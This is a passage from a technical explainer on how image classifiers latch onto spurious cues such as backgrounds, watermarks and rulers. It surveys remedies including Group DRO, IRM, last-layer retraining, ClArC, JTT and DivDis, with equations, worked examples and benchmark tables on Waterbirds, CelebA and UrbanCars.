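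The table shows one update of the weights for cows and camels, using invented losses, equal starting weights and a step size $\eta$ of 0.5.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Factor | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Cows on sand | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.42 |
| Camels on sand | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| Camels on grass | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.65 | 0.25 |

Cows on sand now have a weight of 0.42. Under ERM their weight would be 0.05, their share of the photographs in the earlier example. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the weight to 0.59. In practice, the training step should lower the loss on cows on sand, and the weights then shift towards whichever group has the highest loss.

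When a network fits every training image perfectly, the loss is close to zero in all groups, so this algorithm has almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent this by stopping training early or by raising the usual penalty on large parameters, a thousandfold for CelebA and ten-thousandfold for Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
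|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The same restrictions made ERM worse. A model that cannot fit all the training data has to make some mistakes, and under ERM, mistakes on a rare group add little to the average loss.

Small groups also lose more accuracy from training to test. To allow for this, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C$ = 2, this term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

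After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.9 on CelebA, compared with 88.0 and 83.3 for reweighting. So most of the improvement over ERM comes from balancing the groups, and the changing weights add a few points. The changing weights mattered more in a text task, where reweighting did slightly worse than ERM and Group DRO did 11 points better.

### Invariant risk minimisation

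Sometimes nobody has marked the cue, but the data come from several known environments, such as countries or hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for a representation on which the same last layer is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

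Here $\Phi$ is the whole classifier, $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w$ multiplies the classifier's scores. If changing $w$ slightly from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the classifier is overconfident or underconfident there, and the objective adds a penalty.

The coloured handwritten digits used to study gradient starvation were originally made to test IRM. Colour predicts the label correctly for 80 per cent of the images in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, and shape does so for 75 per cent in both.

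A rule based on colour does best on the pooled data if it gives its answer a probability of 85 per cent, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is 0.087 in the first and −0.087 in the second, so the penalty, which is the sum of the squared slopes, is 0.015. A rule based on shape gives its answer a probability of 75 per cent, which is right in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

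ERM selects the colour rule because its average loss is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the shape rule. Summed over the two environments, the difference is 0.28, so IRM selects the shape rule once $\lambda$ exceeds about 20. Group DRO with the two environments as groups would still select the colour rule, which can reach a loss of 0.50 in the worse environment, still lower than that of the shape rule. The colour rule performs very badly on the test images, where the colour is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

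IRM's main weakness is that it needs enough different environments. If colour were right 85 per cent of the time in both environments, its penalty would also be zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM finds the stable features when the data follow a linear model, but the proof requires more environments as the representation gets larger. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, which include every image classifier discussed here. In linear simulations with three environments, IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM in all eight set-ups, usually by orders of magnitude.

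### Retraining only the last layer

All the methods so far change how the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary because the encoder already represents the core feature, but the last layer gives it too little weight.

ResNet-50 networks trained on versions of Waterbirds were tested twice, once on the usual images and once with each bird on a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

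| Background matches the bird in training | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% of images | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% of images | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The network in the last row was trained without conflict examples, but it classified the birds almost as well as the others when the background could not mislead it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for an image was close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background. A network may therefore have recognised the bird even when it gives a wrong answer on an unusual background.

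Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common.

For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the last step minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_k |w_k|$$

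where $z_i$ is the encoder's output for image $i$, $M$ is the number of images in the balanced set, and $w$ and $b$ are the new layer's parameters. The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from the validation set, which the encoder had not seen, and averaged ten layers trained on different random selections.

The next table compares worst-group accuracies in per cent. The reweighting figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the rest come from the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

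| Method | Group labels used for | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Discarding images to balance groups | Training and validation | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Reweighting | Training and validation | 88.0 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| DFR | Validation only | 92.9 | 88.3 |

DFR does about as well as Group DRO with far fewer group labels and a few minutes of extra computing. However, the ERM row differs from the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who reported 60.0 and 63.7 per cent for the same architecture on the same Waterbirds images. The apparent benefit of any method therefore depends a good deal on how well the baseline was tuned.

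#### When the encoder lacks the core feature

The encoders for Waterbirds were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many species of bird. That pretraining probably accounts for some of their ability to recognise birds, and an encoder trained from scratch may have less useful features.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with small networks trained from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, in which a simple digit sat above a harder image. When the simple digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, a new last layer could recover the harder half almost perfectly. At 100 per cent, it still recovered the harder half when that showed digits or clothing, even from networks whose worst-group accuracy had been zero, but it could not do the same for cars and trucks. Extreme simplicity bias can therefore hide a feature that the encoder has learned, or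 prevent the encoder from learning it well, depending on how much harder the feature is.

The last layer also accounted for only part of the preference for texture. Retraining just that layer on repainted ImageNet photographs raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21 to 34 per cent, whereas training the whole network on them had raised it to 81 per cent.

Another difficulty is that a single unit in the representation can respond to both the core feature and the cue. The last layer can use or ignore that unit, but it cannot separate the two responses unless other units carry the cue separately. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such units in a network trained on skin photographs. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did.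 DFR set 96 per cent of the last layer's weights to zero. Some of the units it kept responded to the lesion in ordinary photographs but to the patch when one was present.

In Le and colleagues' experiment, DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent. The original network had detected about 65 per cent of malignant lesions whether or not they had a patch. Much of the gain may therefore come from balancing the two classes, which made the network more likely to classify a lesion as malignant. They had also pasted the patches onto the malignant images, so the new layer could have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones.

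### Correcting explanations, representations and images

If the cue always sits in a known part of the image, its makers can mark that part and penalise the network for using it. Methods such as Right for the Right Reasons, from 2017, add a term of roughly this form to the loss:

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda \sum_i m_i\,a_i^2$$

The attribution $a_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ affects the output, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere. This method works for a ruler or a watermark, but not for a scanner's trace, which covers the lungs as well as the margins.

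**ClArC.** Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) works on the representation instead. Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender describe several versions in their April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. All start by comparing images of the same class with and without the cue, to find the direction $v$ in which the cue moves the representation. One version, P-ClArC, then removes any difference along that direction:

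$$a' = a - v\,\bigl[v\cdot(a - z)\bigr]$$

Here $a$ is an image's representation at some layer, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average representation of images without the cue. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, and a ruler in the image raises the second without affecting the first. If $a$ is (3, 7) and $z$ is (2, 1), the corrected representation is (3, 1).

Problems start when the cue and the core feature point in similar directions. If they are 30 degrees apart, removing the cue also removes half the length of the core feature. Another version, RR-ClArC, leaves the representation in place and retrains the network with a penalty on how much the score changes along $v$:

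$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\,(\nabla_a f \cdot v)^2$$

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds the missing conflict examples to the data. For each photograph, an image generator produces an edited version, called a counterfactual, that the classifier puts in the other class. A teacher, such as a dermatologist, then judges the edited image. If the generator has only erased the ruler and the classifier's prediction changes to "harmless", the dermatologist will say that the mole is still a melanoma, and CFKD adds the image to the training set with that label. If the generator has changed the mole itself so that it looks harmless, CFKD leaves the image out.

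CFKD needs no group labels and can work even if the original data contain no conflict examples. However, it requires someone to judge the pictures and a generator that can produce pictures worth judging.

### A comparison with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods, not including IRM, under conditions that hospitals might face. They used nine versions of five datasets: artificial squares, smiling faces with a watermark, hair colour with gender as the cue, tissue from two hospitals with or without breast cancer metastases, and ovarian follicles whose size correlates with their stage of growth. Except for the follicles, each version had 800 training and 200 validation images. Each rare group, in which the cue was misleading, had only eight training and two validation images.

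They trained one ResNet-18 for each version by ERM, without pretraining, and then applied every method to that network. The main measure was the unweighted average of the accuracies on the four groups. The table gives means in per cent, calculated from their results. The last two columns cover only the five versions for which SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, produced usable group labels.

| Method | Average of groups, all nine | Worst group, all nine | Average of groups, five, true labels | Average of groups, five, SpRAy labels |
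|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 84.1 | 63.4 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

CFKD had the best average on six of the nine versions. It was the only method that clearly helped with hair colour, where it raised the average from 76.2 to 87.2 per cent on one version. But on one version of the tissue images it did not improve the average, and the worst group's score fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because they could not judge whether the edited tissue looked right.

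The table may not rank the methods fairly. Bender was the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and Delzer later worked on the method too. A network trained on balanced data served as the teacher in place of a human expert, so CFKD drew on information from conflict examples that the other methods never had. A human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures for each dataset of 1,000 photographs, which is more work than marking the cue in every photograph.

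DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, to keep the data equal for all methods. Eight of the nine versions had only 32 of these images, and the network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was almost no loss to learn from. With 372 follicle images, some of which the network still got wrong, DFR raised the average from 72.5 to 82.7 per cent. Group DRO also started from a trained network instead of guiding training from the beginning.

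#### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings, and someone has to choose among the models that different settings produce. If a rare group has only two validation images, luck plays a large part in that choice. A model that classifies 40 per cent of the group correctly will get both images right 16 per cent of the time, so about sixteen in a hundred unrelated models of that quality will look perfect on the group.

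This problem was worst for the two ClArC methods, which required large searches over settings. On the follicles, the P-ClArC model with the best validation score had a test average of 76.6 per cent. Another, which differed only in how it estimated the cue's direction, would have reached 81.1 per cent. That gap is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

Labels from SpRAy made the choice even harder. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 79.8 per cent with true labels but 68.8 per cent with SpRAy's, which was lower than the uncorrected network's score. On the smiling faces, at least one RR-ClArC model trained with SpRAy labels was about as good as the best one trained with true labels, but wrongly labelled validation images led to the selection of a worse model. A few dozen carefully labelled validation images might have helped more here than a better correction method.

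### When ordinary training does as well

Several broader benchmarks since 2021, including one by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, have produced less favourable results for special methods. Delzer and Bender summarise these results as mixed, with ERM sometimes matching or beating the methods designed to replace it. That seems hard to reconcile with a rise from 47 to 89 per cent on CelebA.

The kind of shift is probably part of the explanation. On CelebA, the researchers know the cue, have marked it in every image, and test on exactly the groups they marked. A new hospital or camera may change many things at once, and balancing one marked cue does little about the rest. Tuning also matters, as the spread of ERM results on Waterbirds shows. Tuning ERM as carefully as the rival methods in a benchmark will shrink their lead.

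Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, cite evidence that plain balancing is competitive with more elaborate training when group labels exist. In their own experiments, they trained on ever smaller random samples of Waterbirds, and average accuracy stayed high long after worst-group accuracy had dropped substantially. A team that checks only the average could cut its data, or start with too little, without noticing that its model does worse on rare groups.

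## Cues that nobody has labelled, and several cues at once

Group DRO and DFR both need someone to mark the cue on at least some of the images, which can't happen if nobody has noticed the cue. Several methods try to do without these cue labels. Most of them depend on conflict examples in the data, so they are of little use if the cue agrees with the class label in every image.

### When cue and label always agree

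In the HappyFaces benchmark, every labelled training photograph shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" written across it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD". The classifier then gets a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, for which the right answer is "happy" if the task is to recognise emotions and "sad" if the task is to read text. More training photographs of the same kind would not settle which task is meant.

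*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures this with the spurious ratio, the share of images on which a spurious rule $h$ gives the same answer as the correct rule $h^*$:

$$r = P\,[\,h(x) = h^*(x)\,]$$

A ratio of 1 means the spurious correlation is complete. The labelled part of HappyFaces has a ratio of 1, and the training set of Waterbirds has a ratio of 0.95.

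Suppose one team labels the photographs by expression and another labels them by the written word. Both teams get the same training set, so the same training procedure gives both the same classifier. Whenever face and word conflict, the classifier's answer is right for one team and wrong for the other. Its accuracy on these photographs under one team's labels and its accuracy under the other's therefore add up to 100 per cent, whatever the training procedure. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a more general version, in which two causal models produce exactly the same data but disagree on every group where a cue misleads.

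A method therefore has to add an assumption or more information. For example, someone who knows where the word appears could crop it out. That would defeat the purpose of the benchmark but would be sensible in a real product.

A few conflict examples help, but choosing the rule that best fits the training labels still assumes that the core feature predicts those labels better than the spurious one does. This holds if 5 per cent of the cows and camels stand on the wrong ground, because the animal's shape then fits the labels better than the ground does. It fails for the coloured digits used to test IRM, where colour fits the training labels better than shape.

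### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, uses a model's early mistakes in place of group labels. It trains a first model by ERM, stops early, and then trains the final model with extra weight on the training images the first model got wrong (as described in Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*).

JTT works perfectly on the two-weight cow classifier if training stops after one step, when the classifier's mistakes are exactly the photographs with misleading ground. Giving each of these photographs 19 times the usual weight would balance the groups. After 23 steps the classifier makes no mistakes, so JTT has no photographs to give extra weight to.

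Garg and colleagues calculate how many of the mistakes are conflict examples. If the cue agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the images, and the early model departs from the cue in a share $\varepsilon$ of them, the proportion is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.95, about 72 per cent of the mistakes are conflict examples when $\varepsilon$ = 0.02, but only 17 per cent are when $\varepsilon$ = 0.2.

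JTT assumes that the model learns the cue before the core feature and that its early mistakes come mainly from the cue. Wrong labels break this assumption. Suppose annotators mislabel 10 per cent of the cows and camels at random and the early model uses only the ground. About two thirds of its apparent mistakes are then mislabelled photographs, and JTT gives them extra weight when training the final model.

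### Groups inferred from a biased model

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) also starts from an early, biased model, but uses it to divide the training images into artificial environments. It looks for the division that most strongly violates IRM's requirement that the same classifier suit every environment. If the biased model relies on colour, the best division puts digits with the usual colour in one environment and the rest in the other. IRM or Group DRO can then use these environments as if someone had recorded them.

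This method assumes that the biased model relies on the cue the user wants to remove. If the model already recognises animals by shape, the division may instead separate clearly visible cows from half-hidden ones. Training on those environments would do little to reduce reliance on the ground as a cue.

### Several predictors that disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduces DivDis for complete correlations. The paper tests it on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with every conflict example removed from the training data. It predicts that JTT and Group DRO will fail on these versions because neither method uses unlabelled images.

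DivDis gives one encoder several last layers, $f_1, f_2$ and so on. Each has to fit the labelled images, but training penalises them for giving related answers on a separate set of unlabelled images. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j)$$

$L$ is the loss on the labelled images. $I$ is the mutual information between two layers' answers on the unlabelled images, which is zero if the answers are independent. Ideally, on HappyFaces, one layer learns the expression and the other learns the word. A person can then choose between them by labelling a single smiling face marked "SAD".

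DivDis needs unlabelled images in which the cue and the core feature disagree, preferably often. If face and word conflict in half of the HappyFaces images, the rule based on the face and the rule based on the word have no mutual information. If they conflict in only 10 per cent, the two rules share about 0.53 bits, so the penalty on mutual information counts against the correct pair. This fits the finding that DivDis works best on HappyFaces when about half of the unlabelled images are conflict examples.

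It also works only if at least one of the rules is the intended one. In photographs of moles, one layer could learn to classify by the ruler and another by the camera. Their predictions would differ often enough to satisfy the penalty, but neither layer would be useful for diagnosis.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe* (2025), look for features shared by images of different classes that get the same prediction. If a classifier calls both a gull and a woodpecker over a lake "waterbird", the lake is a likely reason. Their method finds a few directions in the representation that are enough by themselves to produce the shared prediction. It then retrains the last layer to minimise

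$$\frac{\text{loss on the whole representation}}{\text{loss on the shared directions alone}}$$

so the layer has to classify the images correctly without being able to do so from the shared directions. The method assumes that whatever the confused images share is spurious. That is wrong if a classifier mistakes a landbird for a waterbird because of its bill, since the bill is a core feature. On chest X-rays, even randomly chosen directions improved worst-group accuracy, so the gain does not prove that the method found the real cue.

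Garg and colleagues build the inferred groups into the classifier. After a round of training, their neural classification tree splits each class into an "easy" part, which the model got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. The next round treats these as separate categories. On Waterbirds, 82.2 per cent of the landbirds on water were placed in the hard landbird category, and 92.3 per cent of the landbirds on land stayed in the easy one.

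The hard category may still be far from pure. At those rates, it would contain about 150 of the 184 training images of landbirds on water, but it could also contain up to 270 of the far more numerous images of landbirds on land. Garg and colleagues state that their method fails if the rare group's features are easy to learn. When the rare group was an undersampled digit 8, the tree had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7 per cent, compared with 93.9 per cent for ERM.

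Another approach chooses better training images and leaves ERM unchanged. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* trains one network mainly on the images it finds easiest, so that it learns the cue. A second network trains with the first one's log-probabilities added to its scores. If the first network gives a cow on grass a 95 per cent probability of being a cow, the second starts 2.9 points ahead for "cow" and has little left to learn from that photograph. A cow on sand starts 2.9 points behind, so the second network has to rely on the animal itself.

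The method uses the two networks' average losses during training to score separately how hard the cue and the core feature are. It first selects images on which the cue doesn't help, then fills the remaining places using the core scores. On Waterbirds it kept 10 per cent of the training set, or about 480 images, which leaves room for all 240 conflict examples. Ordinary training on the selected images gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for a random tenth.

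This selection assumes that the cue is easier to learn than the core feature. That assumption could fail if large tumours are easier to detect than a scanner's faint trace. The first network would then learn to detect large tumours, and the method would favour scans with small ones without weakening the link between scanner and disease.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, a method that gets extra information from other encoders, such as CLIP and DINO. CHORD uses each encoder to find candidate outliers, which are images that lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. It then tests each encoder's candidates in the original model by shrinking the differences between them and other images. Candidates that move back to their own class get extra weight when CHORD retrains the last layer.

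On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2 to 89.1 per cent. Accuracy was 84.3 per cent using only the original model's representation, and 75.3 per cent when random divisions replaced those from the six other encoders, so the other encoders contributed useful information. But they can't help with a cue they barely encode, and the original representation must already contain the core feature.

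Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, uses a vision-language model to caption images the classifier gets wrong and images it gets right with high confidence. A language model uses the differences between the two sets of captions to suggest possible cues, which an image editor changes. The method correctly identified background as the cue on Waterbirds and gender on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.5 per cent with the benchmark's own exact edits, but only 80.0 with generated edits. On CelebA, generated edits gave 42.8 per cent, slightly below ERM's 44.8. The editor was a large part of the problem, since only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted background edits changed the type of background.

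### Did the methods avoid group labels altogether?

A method can train without group labels and still use them to choose its settings. JTT usually uses them to decide how early to stop and how much weight to add. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy in per cent, alongside the ERM result from the same paper. The JTT and EIIL rows come from the comparison by Garg and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels for tuning | Retrains on validation images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, method | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, method |
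|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Yes | No | 63.3 | 86.7 | 40.3 | 81.1 |
| EIIL | Yes | No | 63.3 | 87.3 | 40.3 | 81.3 |
| Classification tree | No | No | 63.3 | 88.0 | 40.3 | 86.1 |
| ShortcutProbe | No | Yes | 80.3 | 90.8 | 45.6 | 83.4 |
| Memorisation-guided selection | No | No | 81.2 | 91.9 | – | – |
| CHORD | No | Yes | 72.6 | 93.1 | 47.2 | 89.1 |

Without group labels for tuning, JTT can do much worse. Zheng and colleagues tuned it by worst-class accuracy, and it scored 40.6 per cent on CelebA, lower than their ERM model. They also used half of the validation images for training, so the missing group labels may not explain the whole drop.

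The newer methods benefit from the balanced validation set in Waterbirds, which has half of each class on land and half on water. Any method that retrains on those images gets hundreds of conflict examples, even if nobody marks them, and the background no longer predicts the class. Zheng and colleagues' own comparison suggests how much this matters. They gave DFR the same validation images with only class labels, and it scored 90.3 per cent on Waterbirds, close to ShortcutProbe's 90.8. On CelebA, where the validation images are not balanced, DFR scored 72.2 and ShortcutProbe 83.4. The CelebA results are therefore better evidence for ShortcutProbe and CHORD.

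Alavi also tested ShortcutProbe on Spawrious, a benchmark in which classes are correlated with locations. On one version, worst-group accuracy was the same as ERM's, at 55.1 per cent, and on another it fell from 34.1 to 32.7. On UrbanCars, which has two cues, it rose from 20.0 to 88.5. The method can work very well, but its score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on another.

### The watermark on cartons

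Li, Evtimov and colleagues point out in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that most of this research assumes a single cue, while real photographs contain many. The title refers to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

They found one such cue in ImageNet's "carton" class. Many of its training photographs have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. The carton photographs in the validation set have no such watermark, and a ResNet-50 classified only 48 per cent of them correctly, compared with 76 per cent of all validation images.

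To measure the effect, the researchers put a transparent watermark on every validation image. Its characters meant "shortcut" and were different from those in the training images. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, so the watermark still worked as a cue with different text.

However, the average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points. Some of the 26.7-point fall in accuracy probably came from images in which the watermark hid part of the object or disturbed the network in some other way.

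Larger models were less affected. One CLIP model lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a gain of 12 points is only six photographs, but every model tested did better on cartons when the watermark was present. The web images used to train some CLIP models also include watermarked cartons, which may explain why more data did not remove the effect.

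### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two cues under controlled conditions. Each image shows a car in the centre, an object to its right and a background. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training set, 95 per cent of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95 per cent have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars usually have a rural background and a rural object, such as a cow.

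The two cues are independent within each class, so both agree with the label in 90.25 per cent of the images. The background alone misleads in 4.75 per cent, the object alone in another 4.75 per cent, and both in 0.25 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained with ERM was 97.6 per cent accurate on images with this mix.

The table shows how many percentage points each method's accuracy fell below its accuracy on the training mix when one or both cues were misleading.

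| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
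| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Labelling only the background reduced the loss when the background was misleading, but more than doubled it when the object was misleading. Labelling only the object had the opposite effect. When both were misleading, every method in the table did better than ERM.

The JTT results depend on when the first model learns each cue. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background in 82.6 per cent of validation images and the object in 60.6 per cent. Most of its mistakes were therefore on images with a misleading background. After the second pass, both figures were close to 71 per cent. Stopping the first model's training at a different time changed which cue JTT suppressed.

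Common ways of altering training images could make one cue more harmful. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, raised the loss from a misleading background to 45.0 points and lowered the loss from a misleading object to 4.8.

Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, edits the training images to change one kind of cue at a time and trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the last layers' predictions accordingly. The method doesn't need cue labels for individual images, but someone must know what the cues are and how to edit them.

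The researchers report a similar effect on ImageNet, where the evidence is weaker. Training on repainted images, which reduces the influence of texture, increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs.

### Why fixing one cue can make a group worse

Li and colleagues interpret these results as greater reliance on the other cue. Alavi's analysis shows that a group can get worse even if that reliance stays the same. In a simple linear model, each feature adds points for the class it suggests. A feature that is right in a share $u$ of the training images has a strength of

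$$s = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

The model adds the strengths of the features that point to the right class and subtracts the strengths of those that point to a wrong class. Its answer is right if the total is above zero.

Suppose the shape of a car indicates the correct label 90 per cent of the time, the background 95 per cent and the object 90 per cent. Their strengths are then 2.20, 2.94 and 2.20. The table gives the totals for images in which the shape indicates the correct label.

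| Misleading cue | Total with both cues in use | Total without the object |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1.45 | −0.75 |
| Object | 2.94 | 5.14 |
| Both | −2.94 | −0.75 |

When only the background misleads, the model needs the object to classify the image correctly, so removing the object's influence makes it misclassify these images, even though the background's strength is still 2.94. When both cues mislead, removing the object's influence improves the total, but not enough for the model to answer correctly. Both changes are in the same direction as in the Group DRO results with labelled objects.

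Alavi found the same pattern in a real network by adding a watermark to Waterbirds as another cue. Training with randomly swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 per cent with randomised backgrounds, 85.8 per cent with randomised watermarks and 98.2 per cent with both.

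A single worst-group figure can therefore improve while some users get worse results. If the makers of the mole classifier remove only the ruler's influence, it might miss more melanomas in the general clinic's photographs that contain a ruler. That clinic's camera makes the classifier less likely to predict melanoma, and the ruler had been helping to offset this effect.

### Traces that weakened together

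Stojnić and colleagues found that a linear layer they trained to hide JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type. They describe this as contradicting the Whac-A-Mole result, and suggest that the encoder relies on a broad class of fine pixel patterns that several kinds of trace share.

That explanation is plausible because JPEG compression, resizing and camera processing all change fine detail. Removing a direction that responds to all three should weaken all three cues. A background and a fire hydrant have much less in common. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network learned eight artificial cues, and training randomised four of them. Accuracy still fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where the only misleading cues were some or all of the other four, so suppressing some cues did not suppress the rest.

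The training objectives also differ. Group DRO trains the network to predict the class, and the unlabelled cue is still useful for that. The linear layer was not trained to predict class labels, so its objective did not reward strengthening another cue.

The strength of the cues may also matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet is 0.047, while the association between each cue and the label in UrbanCars is 0.9. Removing a weak cue takes away little support from images on which another cue misleads. The test of camera sensitivity also didn't vary JPEG settings and camera type together, so it could have missed a loss of support on particular combinations.

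The two findings are therefore compatible. A direct comparison would be to train classifiers on data in which JPEG setting and camera type both strongly predict the class, hide only the JPEG setting, and measure accuracy on all four combinations of helpful and misleading traces. If shared pixel patterns are the main explanation, accuracy should improve even when only the camera type is misleading. If the lack of a classification objective or the weak association matters more, this improvement should disappear when the last layer is retrained on these data.

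## Shortcuts in models trained on images and text from the web

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned their task from a single collection of photographs. CLIP and the VLMs that use similar encoders learned from hundreds of millions or billions of web images. Those images show cows on beaches as well as in fields, and this variety ought to weaken many accidental links between objects and their surroundings.

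There is some evidence that training on images and text from the web makes models less reliant on shortcuts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that CLIP models coped much better than ImageNet-trained models with several test sets of shifted ImageNet images. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on pictures that contain a spurious cue without the object, including 50 kinds collected by Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP resisted these cues better than linear classifiers did, but it was much worse when a class name was ambiguous ("crane" can be a bird or a machine) or when the image contained text.

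However, Wang and colleagues point out that researchers designed most of these tests around the mistakes of ImageNet models. Web images have their own regularities, such as polar bears appearing mostly on snow, and some web collections also contain the watermarked cartons that mislead ImageNet classifiers. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP classified 88.3 per cent of waterbirds correctly on water backgrounds but 70.1 per cent on land. It classified 99.1 per cent of landbirds correctly on land and 90.5 per cent on water.

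### The backgrounds that mislead CLIP

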